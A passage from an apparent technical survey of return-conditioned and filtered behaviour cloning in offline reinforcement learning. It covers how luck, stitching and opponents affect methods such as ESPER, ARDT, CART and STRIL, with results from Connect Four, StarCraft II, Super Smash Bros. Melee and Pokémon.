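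The theorem suggests labelling games by something that the player controls. In the gambling task, the label could be the average return of all games with the same action, which is −5, −2.5 or 1. A program that asks for 1 will then always play safe. Longer games have too many possible sequences of actions for this, so Paster and colleagues built a method called ESPER that learns which games to put together:

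1. One network sorts the games into groups. Its training rewards groupings that help to predict the player's actions and penalises those that help to predict what the environment does next.
2. A second network learns the average return in each group.
3. The policy learns to predict actions from the situation and the group's average return.

Paster and colleagues trained several programs on 100,000 steps of random play in the gambling task. ESPER and Conservative Q-Learning, a form of offline reinforcement learning that estimates action values cautiously, both averaged 1.0, the maximum. A Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 with its best target return. ESPER also did better than the Decision Transformer at two more complicated games. However, ESPER loses much of the simplicity of cloning. It needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and the two competing goals in its first step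 can make training sensitive to the settings.

### The cost of a little luck

Theorem 2.1 covers only programs that succeed every time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues calculated how far a program can fall short when luck is rare. Their Theorem 1 considers games of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and makes three assumptions:

- From every starting position, at least a share α of the recorded games achieve the target return.
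- Each action has its expected reward and leads to its expected next situation with probability at least 1 − ε.
- The program subtracts each reward from its target as it goes along.

The program's average return then falls short of the average target by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H².

It follows that, for some choice of targets, the program comes within ε (1/α + 3) H² of the best policy. It also follows that the program matches the best policy exactly if ε is zero, the targets are the highest achievable returns, and the recorded games sometimes reach those returns. This holds even if the starting position is random.

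The bound includes 1/α because when few games reach the target, most of those that do may be lucky. If one game in 1,000 is lucky and one in 1,000 reaches the target, the games that reach it may all be lucky ones. The bound is also useful only when surprises are very rare. For games of 40 steps and a target that 1% of games reach, the bound on the shortfall is 1.65 out of a possible 40 if there is one surprise in every 100,000 steps. With one surprise in every 1,000 steps, the bound is 165, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall can't exceed 40.

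The problem arises even in a simple choice between two actions, so it is not just a weakness of the proof. The first action always returns 0.99, while the second returns 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The recorded players choose each action half the time. A program given a target return of 1, the highest in the data, always chooses the second action and averages 0.01. A target of 0.99 would solve the problem, but the developer has to know to set it. In the previous section's game with the rare good move, no target would work.

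### Scores that nobody achieved

A program can fail to find good play even in a deterministic game if no recorded game had a high enough score. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a game of H steps that begins with a choice between two roads. On the better road, each correct action is worth 1 point, but the recorded players choose the correct action only 10% of the time, and one mistake ends the scoring. On the poorer road, each correct action is worth 0.5 points, and the players choose it half the time.

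A score of k requires k correct actions on the better road, so its probability there is proportional to 0.1^k. On the poorer road it requires 2k correct actions, so its probability is proportional to 0.5^(2k), or 0.25^k. A score of 5 is about 98 times as likely on the poorer road, and a program given a target of 5 will nearly always take that road. Only a score above H/2, the maximum on the poorer road, shows that a game took the better one. At most one game in 10^(H/2) reaches such a score, which is one in 10 billion for a game of 20 steps.

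Offline reinforcement learning with action values does not need a high-scoring game in its data. A few hundred games would normally show that a correct action on the better road gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same situation, and the program could calculate the action values from that.

Keeping only a top percentage of games has the same weakness. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved almost the same bound for this rule, with the cut-off score in place of the target. To match the best policy, the developer may have to keep a share of games that shrinks exponentially with H, and the program learns nothing from the games below the cut-off. A single cut-off for all games can also remove every game that began from a difficult position, so the theorem requires some successful games from each starting position.

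Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the effect of coverage by moving a simulated point around a plane. The training data were 100 random walks that drifted towards one corner. In one version, the reward was 1 per step inside a goal region and −1 per step in a ring around it. Walks that reached the goal usually spent more time in the ring than in the goal, so hardly any had a positive total, and the programs given a high target return never learned to reach it. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, the same programs did well, though not as well as the best method that estimated action values.

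### Joining parts of different games

A label for a whole game gives all its moves the same credit or blame. Suppose some club players choose a sound opening half the time and a hopeless one otherwise. The sound opening leads to a winning endgame, but these players always misplay it. Other players start from a practice position, reach the same endgame and always win. Following the sound opening with the second group's endgame play would win from the opening position, but nobody has won a game that started there. A filter for wins would discard the sound opening along with the bad endgame play.

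Filtered cloning can combine parts of different won games that pass through the same position, but it cannot use the good part of a lost game. A method that estimates the value of best play could do so here, because it would learn from the second group that the endgame is winning and then give the opening a high value too. Researchers call this ability stitching.

A program that sees the whole history may be even worse at stitching. After the sound opening, the history identifies the game as one of the first group's, and those players always lost in the program's training data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found this in their simulated plane. All the recorded walks from the test start went up and missed the goal, while walks from another start crossed their path and reached it. A program that saw only the current position did almost as well as the methods that estimate action values. It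 followed the usual route upward until it came to positions from which other walks had reached the goal. A Decision Transformer, which sees the history, kept going up. When the researchers added walks that turned right from the test start, the simpler program also failed.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, propose changing only how the target return is set. At each step, the program's target is the highest return that any recorded game earned from the current situation onwards, rather than a target fixed at the start minus the rewards received so far. In their example, three games with scores of 80, 81 and 75 pass through the same situations. The usual program can at best repeat the 81-point game. The modified program starts in the same way, finds that another game earned more from the second step onwards, and switches to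 that game's actions.

Liu and colleagues proved that the new rule does at least as well as any set of targets that follows the usual subtraction. In the chess example, though, it would solve only half the problem. Because the first group lost every game, the rule would choose their sound opening no more often than their hopeless one, and so would reach the endgame only half the time. Liu and colleagues also proved that a version that looks several steps ahead can find the best policy the data support.

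In practice, a network has to estimate the highest recorded return, and the right percentile to use depends on how rare good runs are. When 10% of the recorded runs in a simulated maze reached the goal, the program could join routes if the network estimated the 95th percentile of returns, but not the 85th. When only 1% reached the goal, the program needed the 99th percentile. On nine standard locomotion datasets, a simple network achieved a total score of 602 with the new rule, compared with 524 with the best of three fixed targets. In a medium-sized maze where success depends on joining routes, the rule raised the score only from 0.1 to 0.4 out of 100.

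The repair does not account for luck. In the gambling task, the highest return and the 99th percentile are both 5, so the repaired program would set its target return to 5 and take the large gamble. Liu and colleagues' theorem that the estimated rule exactly matches its ideal version assumes a deterministic environment.

### Asking for many different outcomes

The averaging problem that Eysenbach and colleagues identified (see the previous section) affects programs that learn from games collected under a mix of requests.

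A small example shows how the loss arises. Suppose a program is ordered to leave a building by the left or the right exit, equally often. Turning towards an exit leads there 80% of the time and to the other exit 20%. The program currently turns the correct way in 90% of its runs, so it succeeds in 74%. The developer then pools all the runs and labels each one with the exit it reached instead of the exit it was ordered to take. Half of all the turns are to the left, but left turns make up 80% of the runs that ended at the left exit. A clone trained on these runs therefore turns the correct way only 80% of the time, and its success rate falls to 68%.

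Eysenbach and colleagues correct this by training a second clone that predicts actions without seeing the outcome. For any action, the first clone's probability divided by the second's is proportional to the action value for the requested outcome. Multiplying the program's old probabilities for that request by this ratio improves the old policy without averaging it with the others. In the example, the ratio is 1.6 for a correct turn and 0.4 for a wrong one. The program then turns correctly 97% of the time and succeeds in 78% of runs.

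The size of the problem depends on how much the requests overlap. If different requests take the program to different situations, there is nothing to average. If the requests call for similar actions, sharing data between them can help by reducing noise. Eysenbach and colleagues found that the correction improved the median result by only 3% on a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, but by 149% when they skewed the actions in the data and by 62% when they skewed the goals. They suspect that the standard tasks are easy for outcome-conditioned cloning because the data happen to be close to uniform.

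### The case for conditioning on outcomes

The strongest evidence for these methods comes from Emmons and colleagues, who compared them with value-based methods on D4RL, a collection of recorded runs from simulated robots. The scores below are averages over several datasets. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches an expert.

| Method | Mazes | Kitchen tasks | Locomotion, all data | Locomotion, random data |
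|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all runs | 16.7 | 51.5 | 39.6 | 2.9 |
| Filtered cloning | 41.4 | 36.7 | 56.2 | 2.6 |
| Decision Transformer | 19.8 | – | 57.0 | 3.9 |
| Simple network, asking for a return | 25.6 | 1.0 | 54.7 | 3.8 |
| Simple network, asking for a goal | 53.5 | 54.0 | – | – |
| Conservative Q-Learning | 50.6 | 48.2 | 63.0 | 10.1 |

A simple network given a goal, such as a location in the maze, slightly outperformed Conservative Q-Learning on the maze and kitchen tasks. This was surprising because most of these datasets contain few complete solutions and seem to require stitching. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a location helps the network generalise across space in a way that a target return cannot. However, the developer has to know how the task defines its reward in order to choose the goal.

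Cloning methods are also easier to get working. Conservative Q-Learning's published score in the mazes is 50.6, but Emmons and colleagues reached only 11.4 when they tried to reproduce it. Value-based methods can be especially unstable with little data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that asking for a return worked better than simple value-based methods when a simulated robot hand had only 25 human demonstrations to learn from. With 5,000 expert runs, the value-based methods caught up.

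These results provide little evidence about luck, because the D4RL tasks are deterministic or close to it, but they do show two other weaknesses of cloning. When the data came from random play, Conservative Q-Learning scored more than twice as much as any cloning method, though every score was low. The target return also needed tuning for each task. On one walking task, a program given a target of 100 scored about 70, and one given a target of 110 scored about 105. The dataset combined runs by a mediocre policy and an expert, and the program could imitate either but nothing in between. Emmons and colleagues had to find the right target by testing the program in the environment, which a developer with only recorded data cannot do.

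Filtering can also lower the score. In one of the kitchen datasets, a small set of human demonstrations that all complete the task, cloning every demonstration scored 65.0 and cloning only the top 10% scored 4.0, probably because the filter left too little data.

When the only reward is 1 for success, training on all runs and then asking for success has the same ideal policy as cloning only the successful runs. Failed runs can therefore help only if the network learns something from them that also applies to successful ones. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) tests this directly by comparing an ordinary Decision Transformer with one trained only on successes, and both with a simpler network trained by filtered cloning.

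The mazes in Emmons and colleagues' comparison have this kind of reward. In the smallest maze, filtered cloning scored 60.0, slightly below the two programs conditioned on a high return, the simple network (64.4) and the Decision Transformer (65.6). In the medium and large mazes, filtered cloning scored between 28 and 42, while neither of the other two reached 8.

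## Experiments in small games with chance and opponents

Board games and puzzles are better than the nearly deterministic maze and robot tasks for testing how much luck hurts a program that copies winners. Researchers can program the opponent, and in some games they know what perfect play would achieve.

### 2048 and Connect Four

In the puzzle game 2048, a player slides numbered tiles around a grid. Two equal tiles merge into one of twice the value, and a new tile appears in a random empty square after each move. Paster and colleagues used a version that the player wins by making a 128 tile. Their recorded games mixed random and expert play. The return depends only on winning, so conditioning a Decision Transformer on the highest return means conditioning it on a win, and its ideal policy is the filtered clone.

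When a win scored 1 and any other result 0, the Decision Transformer averaged 0.57, Conservative Q-Learning 0.70 and ESPER 0.81. ESPER's score shows that a much better policy was available, so the Decision Transformer's proxy gap was at least 24 percentage points. Part of that gap may come from a poor fit rather than luck. In the larger mazes of the previous section, filtered cloning scored far higher than a Decision Transformer, although both have the same ideal policy, so filtered cloning might have done better here too.

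In 2048, ESPER's groups corresponded to random and expert behaviour. ESPER labels each game with its group's average return, so a random player's lucky wins get a low label and an expert's unlucky losses get a high one. A program given a high average as its target therefore copies the expert's games, including the losses. This is close to expert cloning, although the training data did not identify the expert's games.

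In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping pieces into the columns of an upright board, and the first to line up four pieces wins. Paster and colleagues' opponent usually played perfectly, but on rare occasions it would not play in the rightmost column. A player who builds a line in that column wins if the opponent fails to block it. The opponent makes this mistake in every game won by this attack, so a program that imitates the moves in won games will sometimes attack there as if the mistake were certain. ESPER avoids this by grouping the failed attacks with the successful ones.

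Paster and colleagues' paper gives inconsistent Connect Four scores for the return-conditioned program. Its average return is 0.2 or less in the text but 0.8 in the table of results. An appendix reports 0.24 for a small, simpler network, so the text and the table may describe different networks. ESPER did better by either figure, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

Paster and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. ESPER improved with more games but the return-conditioned program did not, as the theory predicts.

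### Best response and sound play

ESPER treats an opponent as a source of chance, like the new tiles in 2048. This works if the opponent at test time plays like the opponents in the records. The odds of a new tile never change, but a new opponent may be stronger than those in the records, and one who adapts can look for the program's weaknesses.

Game theorists therefore distinguish two aims. Let J(π, σ) be the average result of policy π against opponent σ. A best response to σ is a policy that maximises J(π, σ), so a win-maximising policy is a best response when only wins count. A sound policy instead maximises the result against whichever opponent is worst for it:

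best response: max over π of J(π, σ)

sound play: max over π of min over σ of J(π, σ).

Tic-tac-toe shows how the two aims can differ. All nine opening moves lead to a draw if both sides play perfectly, but some are harder to answer than others. After a corner opening, only one of the eight replies, the centre, avoids a loss, compared with four after a centre or edge opening.

Suppose the opponent picks a first reply at random and plays perfectly afterwards. A player who plays perfectly after the opening wins 87.5% of games that open in a corner and 50% of the others. An engine that judges moves only by their result under perfect play rates all nine squares equally, so a program that copies it and breaks ties at random wins 66.7% of its games. If the recorded players also chose their openings at random, a clone of the winners opens in a corner 58.3% of the time and wins 71.9% of its games.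 Copying the winners wins about 5 percentage points more often than copying the engine against this opponent, and does no worse against a perfect one.

A different position shows the danger. Player X holds the top-left and bottom-right corners, and O holds the centre and the top-middle square. O is threatening to complete the middle column. X can block at the bottom-middle square, after which correct play leads to a draw. X can instead take the bottom-left corner, which threatens to complete both the left column and the bottom row. But the empty square in the bottom row also completes O's column, so a competent O plays there and wins.

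Now suppose that O always blocks a threat, chooses at random when there are two, and never notices its own winning moves. The double threat then wins half the time and loses the other half, while the block always draws. If only wins count, the double threat is the best response. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, both moves average 0 against this O, so the best move depends on the scoring as well as the opponent. A clone of the winners will play the double threat every time, because no recorded game with the block ended in a win, and it will lose every such game against a competent opponent.

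### A one-move game with a hidden refutation

*Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) uses an even smaller game to show that ESPER's averages can also mislead. The player chooses one of two moves, the opponent replies, and the game ends. Either move can earn 6 points if the opponent replies badly. Against the best reply, the first move earns 0 and the second earns 1. In the recorded games both sides play at random, and the first move earns more on average.

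Suppose the first move has three replies, worth 0, 5 and 6 points to the player, and the second has two, worth 1 and 6. Against random replies, the moves average 3.67 and 3.5 points. A program conditioned on a return of 6 points copies the games that earned 6. These make up one third of the games with the first move and half of those with the second, so the program plays the first move 40% of the time. A program conditioned on the highest expected return, as ESPER is, always plays the first move.

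| Program | Plays the first move | Average against random replies | Average against best replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a return of 6 | 40% | 3.57 | 0.6 |
| Asks for the highest expected return | 100% | 3.67 | 0 |
| Asks for the highest guaranteed return | 0% | 3.5 | 1 |

Choosing the move with the highest expected return is the best response to the recorded opponents but gives the worst result against a good one. Sound play gives up only 0.17 points against random replies in this example, but the loss can be much larger. If the first move's replies gave 0, 50 and 60 points, sound play would give up more than 33.

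Tang and colleagues also proved a condition under which a program given a target outcome will achieve it. The condition resembles Paster and colleagues' condition on luck, but it concerns the opponent. If the game's own transitions don't depend on the outcome once both players have moved, the program always achieves its target against an opponent who replies as the recorded opponents did in games with that outcome. When the target is a win, this opponent makes the losers' mistakes as often as they occur in the won games. Even the ordinary recorded opponents are harder to beat, because they also played the games they won.

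Lowering the target return does not always solve the problem. A target of 1 works in the one-move game, because only the second move can earn exactly 1. But Tang and colleagues also tested the gambling task with an opponent who chooses the outcome of each gamble. The safe action again gives the best guaranteed return, which is 1, yet a Decision Transformer with a target of 1 still took the small gamble some of the time, because that gamble had also returned 1 in the records.

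### Relabelling games by their worst case

Tang and colleagues' method, ARDT, changes the labels before the cloning begins. The new label for a move is the return that the player can still secure if the opponent finds the best reply and the player then continues as well as possible:

Q̃(s, a) = min over replies b of { r + E[max over next moves a′ of Q̃(s′, a′)] }.

Here r is the immediate reward and s′ is the player's next situation. Both the minimum and the maximum cover only moves that appear in the records. The procedure has these steps:

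1. Train two networks to predict the recorded returns. One predicts the value of the player's move, and the other predicts the value after the opponent has replied.
2. Adjust the first network towards the lowest value among the recorded replies, and the second towards the highest value among the player's next moves.
3. Repeat this until the results at the end of a game have influenced the values of its first moves. In Connect Four, where the recorded games last at most 22 steps, Tang and colleagues used 44 rounds.
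4. Replace the return recorded after each move with the first network's estimate.
5. Train a Decision Transformer on the relabelled games and ask it for a high return.

The networks find approximate minimums and maximums with expectile regression, which penalises errors in one direction more than in the other. The parameter α controls the imbalance. At α = 0.5 both directions count equally, and the network learns an average, as in ESPER. Tang and colleagues mostly used α = 0.01, which penalises an estimate of the minimum 99 times as heavily when it is too high as when it is too low.

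In the worked example, α = 0.01 gives the first move a value of 0.11 and the second a value of 1.05, close to their true worst cases of 0 and 1. As α rises, both estimates move towards the averages, and the first move's estimate overtakes the second's at about α = 0.28. The choice of α therefore determines how much the program relies on the opponent's mistakes.

Taking the maximum over the player's later moves also corrects filtered cloning's bias against moves that the recorded players followed up badly. In the earlier game, relabelling would give the sharp move its full value of 1, because a winning follow-up appears in the records. But this method estimates action values and uses cloning only as its last step, so ARDT's results are evidence about a mixture of offline reinforcement learning and cloning.

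#### Results in Connect Four

Tang and colleagues generated their games with a program that plays Connect Four perfectly, which they weakened by replacing some of its moves with random ones. A "70% optimal" player makes the perfect program's move 70% of the time and a random move otherwise. The training set combined games between weak players (30% optimal moving first, 50% optimal moving second) with games between strong ones (90% optimal on both sides). The trained programs always moved first, with a win as the requested outcome. The scores below are averages, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

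| Program | 30% optimal opponent | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 0.18 | −0.28 | −0.57 | −1 |
| ESPER | 0.44 | 0 | −0.42 | −0.98 |
| ARDT | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.02 | −1 |

ARDT's clearest advantage is against the 70% optimal opponent, where it broke even while the other two lost far more often than they won. Its lead over ESPER against the 50% optimal opponent is within the variation between training runs. The first player can always win at Connect Four, so the best possible score is 1 in every column. No program did well against the perfect opponent, and the Decision Transformer and ARDT lost every game, a proxy gap of 100 percentage points.

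One likely reason is that the data cover too few positions. Each of Tang and colleagues' datasets contains a million moves, which cover a tiny fraction of the possible Connect Four positions, and the relabelling can only account for replies recorded in the data. A perfect opponent soon reaches positions where the strongest reply is missing.

Against the 50% optimal opponent, the Decision Transformer also did no better than the weaker of the two groups of players it learned from. When Tang and colleagues recorded these weak first players against opponents of exactly this strength, the players averaged −0.23. The Decision Transformer, trained partly on such games and asked to win, averaged −0.28. The guarantee that copying winners never lowers the win rate does not cover this case, because the test opponent differed from the recorded mixture and a trained network is not the ideal clone.

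The Connect Four players also make mistakes differently from people. They are perfect programs with random moves mixed in, so they are as likely to blunder in an obvious position as in a difficult one. People make most of their mistakes in difficult positions and tend to repeat the same ones. Wins over people may therefore involve different kinds of luck, and these scores don't show how much that would change the result.

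#### The cost of caution

Too much caution can lower a program's score against a weak opponent. Tang and colleagues varied α in Connect Four against an opponent that played half its moves at random. As α fell, the program's score rose and then dropped, because at 0.01 the program guarded against replies that this opponent seldom played. It still did better than the Decision Transformer. A developer who knows the opponent would choose a higher α than one who does not, and finding the best value requires test games.

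Tang and colleagues also tested simulated robots whose movements an opponent could disturb. They measured each program's average return against each of eight opponents and recorded the lowest. ARDT's lowest average was the best of the three programs on five of nine datasets, ESPER's on three and the Decision Transformer's on one. On one dataset for a hopping robot, ARDT scored 478 by this measure, compared with 112 for the Decision Transformer and 67 for ESPER. ESPER scored highest on two of the three datasets for a running robot.

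### Chance and an opponent together

In all of Tang and colleagues' main tests, as in chess, the two players' moves fully determine what happens next. In backgammon, the dice also affect it. When a recorded game turns out well because of the dice, ARDT can treat the luck as a good choice by the player, because its search for the highest value also covers random outcomes.

Tang, Cheng and Kumar (2025), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, give an example with three opening moves. Two of them always earn 8 points. After the third, the opponent has two replies. One reply takes the player to a good position, where the best choice earns 15. The other takes the player there only 10% of the time, and otherwise to a position where the best choice earns 5. The opponent will prefer the second reply, which gives the player an average of

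0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6.

The third opening is therefore worth 6, and the player should choose one of the others. But for each reply, the records contain games in which the player earned 15. If ARDT takes the highest value that followed a reply, it values the third opening at 15 and chooses it.

The 2025 method, CART, averages over chance before finding the opponent's best reply. A third network learns the value of each position when the player continues as well as possible. For each move and reply, CART averages the values of the positions that followed, weighted by how often each occurred, and then takes the lowest average among the opponent's replies. In the example, it values the first two openings at 8 and the third at 6. A Decision Transformer then learns from the relabelled games, as in ARDT.

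The researchers tested CART on small invented games, using 100,000 recorded games of random play that covered every possible course of play. Against an opponent who replied perfectly, CART had the highest average return across five games, ahead of ARDT and the ordinary Decision Transformer. Because the data covered every course of play, these experiments tested only the labels. Results from Connect Four suggest that missing replies can be a bigger problem than wrong labels. The researchers left larger games, including simple forms of poker, to future work.

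ARDT can still perform well in a game with chance. An appendix to the 2024 paper reports results for a version of the one-move game in which the sound move randomly leads to the wrong branch 10% of the time, so the best guaranteed average is 0.9. ARDT reached 0.90 at α = 0.01, compared with 0.49 for the Decision Transformer and 0.11 for ESPER. The sound move was still the better choice in this version, and the other move had no rare jackpot to inflate its apparent value.

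### Choosing players instead of games

Relabelling keeps all the games and changes the target given to the program. A filter can also account for opponents if it does not score a player by the result of a single game. *Learning Strategy Representation for Imitation Learning in Multi-Agent Games* (Lei, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents STRIL, a method that filters games by how badly other players could exploit the strategy used in them. STRIL works without records of who played each game.

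They define a strategy's exploited level as

EL = E[−r | r ≤ 0],

where r is the strategy's expected result against one of the recorded players. The average leaves out every opponent whom the strategy beats, so it measures the size of the defeats and gives no credit for wins. Suppose one player always beats six of seven opponents and always loses to the seventh, while another player breaks even with all seven. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, their exploited levels are 1 and 0. A win filter would keep 86% of the first player's games and 50% of the second's. STRIL would prefer the second player's games, including the losses.

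To estimate the exploited level, STRIL first trains a network to predict a player's actions from what the player can see and a short list of numbers specific to each game played. Training adjusts the lists along with the network, so games played in a similar style end up with similar lists. A second, smaller network learns to predict the exploited level from these lists, using results from only 5% of the games. The developer then keeps the games with the lowest predicted levels and trains a clone on them.

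Lei and colleagues also tried a filter that doesn't require the results of the games. It keeps the games whose actions are easiest to predict, on the assumption that weak players act more randomly. This is often true of programs early in training, but it is false in rock-paper-scissors, where choosing at random is the only strategy that nobody can exploit.

They tested the filters on a two-player version of the video game Pong, on Limit Texas Hold'em (poker with fixed bet sizes) and on Connect Four. The recorded players were programs saved at different stages of training. Each clone played 2,000 games against each of these programs, and its score is its lowest average result against any of them. In Pong and Connect Four, the average result is the share of wins minus the share of losses. In Hold'em, it is the average number of chips won or lost.

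| Games used for behaviour cloning | Pong | Hold'em | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games | −0.83 | −1.26 | −0.35 |
| Least random games | −0.61 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Least exploited games | −0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Strongest player's games only | −0.04 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

In Hold'em and Connect Four, the unfiltered clone lost to at least one recorded player, while the clone filtered by exploited level beat them all. The filtered clone also scored slightly higher than a clone of the strongest player alone, perhaps because the filter kept good games by several players, leaving more data. In Pong, the filtered clone still lost about two-thirds of its games against its most difficult opponent. The clone of the strongest player nearly broke even, so the filter must have kept a lot of weaker play.

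These scores measure something between best response and sound play. A clone with a good worst score has no serious weakness that a recorded player exploits, but it might have one that a new opponent could exploit. The experiments don't include a clone trained only on won games, so they don't show how much better STRIL is than the ordinary win filter.

The filters also benefited from testing against the opponents, which Lei and colleagues needed to find the best share of games to keep in each case. Performance generally improved as the exploited-level filter became stricter, down to the best 10% of games, and often fell when only 5% remained.

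## Large collections of human games

A stricter filter raises the quality of the training games but leaves fewer of them. Lei and colleagues faced this trade-off with games between programs, but researchers can generate more of those. With human games, they are limited to what people have already played, though for popular online games that can still be hundreds of thousands of games or more.

### StarCraft II

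*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) measured this trade-off in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players build armies and fight over a map they can only partly see. Blizzard, the game's publisher, had released about 20 million games from its online ladder, which matches players of similar strength. The researchers kept recent games by players rated above 3,500 on a scale from 0 to about 7,000, the top 22% of players. This left 1.4 million games, or 2.8 million records with each player's side counted separately, containing about 3.5 billion actions.

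Most of the clones were trained on 10 billion actions, counting repeats. They were tested against the game's "very hard" bot, the strongest built-in opponent without unfair advantages.

| Main training data | Records | Fine-tuning data | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings above 3,500, wins and losses | 2,776,466 | – | 84% |
| Ratings above 6,000, wins and losses | 64,894 | – | 65% |
| Ratings above 6,000, wins only | 32,447 | – | 51% |
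| Ratings above 3,500, wins and losses | 2,776,466 | 21,836 wins, ratings above 6,200 | 89% |

The win rate was 14 percentage points lower when the network copied only the winners, but this may be partly because the win filter halved a training set that was already too small. Over 10 billion training actions, a network would see each action in the full collection about 3 times, each one by the top players about 120 times, and each one in their wins about 240 times. With that much repetition, a network starts to memorise particular games. Mathieu and colleagues also found that 10% of the full collection, about 280,000 records, was enough for a win rate close to the best, but performance dropped considerably with less data, and both sets of top players' games are far smaller than that.

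Isolating the effect of copying winners would require comparing the 32,447 wins with an equally large random sample of the same players' wins and losses, which the experiment did not do. It also had no fine-tuning run on both wins and losses above 6,200, so the rise from 84% to 89% could be due to the stronger players, the win filter or the extra billion training actions. Extra training is the least likely explanation, because this type of network stopped improving after about 10 billion actions. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per setting, so a 5-point difference is weak evidence. The drops of 19 and 33 points are much less likely to be due to chance.

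The results show that discarding most of the data hurts performance, and suggest that a small set of excellent games is more useful at the end of training. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program that DeepMind published in 2019, had already used this order, training its network first on the full set of games and then on the best ones.

#### Using the results without discarding games

Mathieu and colleagues also trained two offline actor-critic programs, which use the results of games to judge individual actions. Part of the network, the critic, learns to predict the final result from the current situation. Training then makes a recorded action more likely if the predicted result improved after it, and less likely if the prediction got worse. The programs can therefore learn to repeat good actions from lost games and avoid blunders from won ones.

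Like the fine-tuned clone, these programs started from the clone of all games and trained on another billion actions. The table gives their win rates against the same bot with two ways of choosing actions. In ordinary sampling, the program plays each action with its learned probability. Sharper sampling raises each probability to the power of 1.25 and rescales the results to sum to 1, so likely actions become more likely. The Elo ratings come from games with sharper sampling against a wider set of opponents, and the scale sets the built-in bot at 1,000.

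| Program | Ordinary sampling | Sharper sampling | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of all games | 84% | 88% | 1,380 |
| Fine-tuned clone | 90% | 95% | 1,485 |
| Offline actor-critic | 93% | 98% | 1,548 |
| Emphatic offline actor-critic | 93% | 97% | 1,563 |

By the usual Elo formula, the fine-tuned clone would score about 65% against the original clone, and the offline actor-critic about 59% against the fine-tuned clone. Sharper sampling helped the original clone almost as much as fine-tuning did and required no training.

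However, estimating values was not reliably better than cloning. Deep Q-learning, which estimates a value for every possible action, never beat the bot. Several more cautious methods based on action values won 83–84% of their games, no more than the clone. The actor-critic programs worked only when the critic learned to predict the recorded players' results and then stayed fixed. When the critic was updated to follow the new policy, the win rate rose at first and then fell. All of these programs were far weaker than the final version of AlphaStar, which had an Elo of 2,968 after playing huge numbers of new games.

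### Ratings instead of results

On a ladder with perfect matchmaking, every player would win half their games. A win filter would keep half of each player's games, so the mix of strong and weak players would stay the same. Mathieu and colleagues point out that the winner of a game between two weak players would consistently lose to the loser of a game between two professionals.

Even when the players differ in strength, one result is a poor guide to who is better. *Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in ranked games of Super Smash Bros. Melee, a two-player fighting game, Master-ranked players won 61.0% of their 140,043 games against players one rank below, in Diamond. A filter that keeps the winner would therefore choose the lower-ranked player in 39% of these games. A rating combines many results, so luck affects it less. For a player who wins 61% of the time, the standard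 error of the win rate is 15 percentage points over 10 games and 5 over 100.

A rating set before the game also doesn't depend on luck during that game. It shares this advantage with ESPER's group averages, described earlier, but doesn't need a network to group the games. It is related to the opponent's strength, because matchmaking gives strong players strong opponents, so a program that imitates strong players should be less likely to rely on mistakes that only weak opponents make. However, a rating describes a player and not a move, so the clone also copies a top player's blunders.

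The StarCraft networks received the player's rating as an input during training, and the researchers set it to the highest value for test games. The clone that won 84% was therefore already set to imitate top players, and it had also learned from the other players' games. This may be one reason filtering by rating did not help.

Mathieu and colleagues also tried outcome-conditioned cloning, but conditioning on a win made no difference, and the network seemed to ignore the outcome input. They attribute this to the unpredictable opponents and the method's weakness at stitching together good play from different games.

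The label also contains very little information, only one bit when the players are evenly matched. If a program sees all of the game so far, knowing who won can improve its predictions of the winner's actions by at most one bit over the whole game. Each side takes about 1,260 actions, so the average improvement is less than 0.001 bits per action. This limit is not exact for these StarCraft programs, which had no memory of earlier play, but it suggests why the label made so little difference in training.

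### Adding the filter in stages

Janati and colleagues used a similar order of training for Melee, with about 840,000 games by players ranked Platinum (the rank below Diamond) or higher. They first trained networks with 10 million and 75 million parameters to predict both players' controller inputs 60 times a second. They then continued training at a lower learning rate on all games, then on winners of any rank, then on Master and Diamond winners, and then on Master winners only. A final mixture contained about 90% Master winners and 10% Diamond winners.

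The larger network's win rate rose from 45.4% to 80.9% in 152 games against a fixed set of other programs. The smaller one, which also learned from the larger network's action probabilities, improved from 32.2% to 69.7%. Every stage had enough data, since the records of Master winners alone numbered 256,532.

This still doesn't isolate the effect of the filter, because the learning rate, the amount of training and the choice of games all changed together. The prediction errors give some idea of how much each stage contributed. For the larger network, a weighted average of the error on Master and Diamond winners' inputs fell from 0.775 to 0.725. About 41% of that drop came in the first stage at the lower learning rate, before any filtering, another 11% came in the stage with winners of any rank, and the remaining 48% came after the filter began to select by rank as well. The gain in wins can't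 be divided this way, because the researchers compared win rates only before and after the whole sequence.

The Melee results also show that average prediction error can be a misleading guide to which network wins more. At the end of this training, the smaller network predicted the inputs of players in general slightly worse than the larger network had before the filtered stages (an error of 0.770 compared with 0.765), but it won 69.7% of its games, compared with 45.4% for the larger one. The smaller network had the lower error on strong winners' inputs.

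Both networks then trained by reinforcement learning on new games they played. Against an additional opponent, the smaller network won 23 of 68 games as a clone and all 68 after this training. The clone's proxy gap against this opponent was therefore about 66 percentage points, and the network's size did not cause it. The larger network improved from 25 wins to 58.

### Pokémon, where luck matters more

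In competitive Pokémon, two players with hidden teams choose their moves at the same time, and chance affects many outcomes. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Grigsby, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed 475,000 human battles from the public logs of the website Pokémon Showdown. It compared behaviour cloning with offline reinforcement learning on the resulting 950,000 records, using networks of 15, 50 and 200 million parameters.

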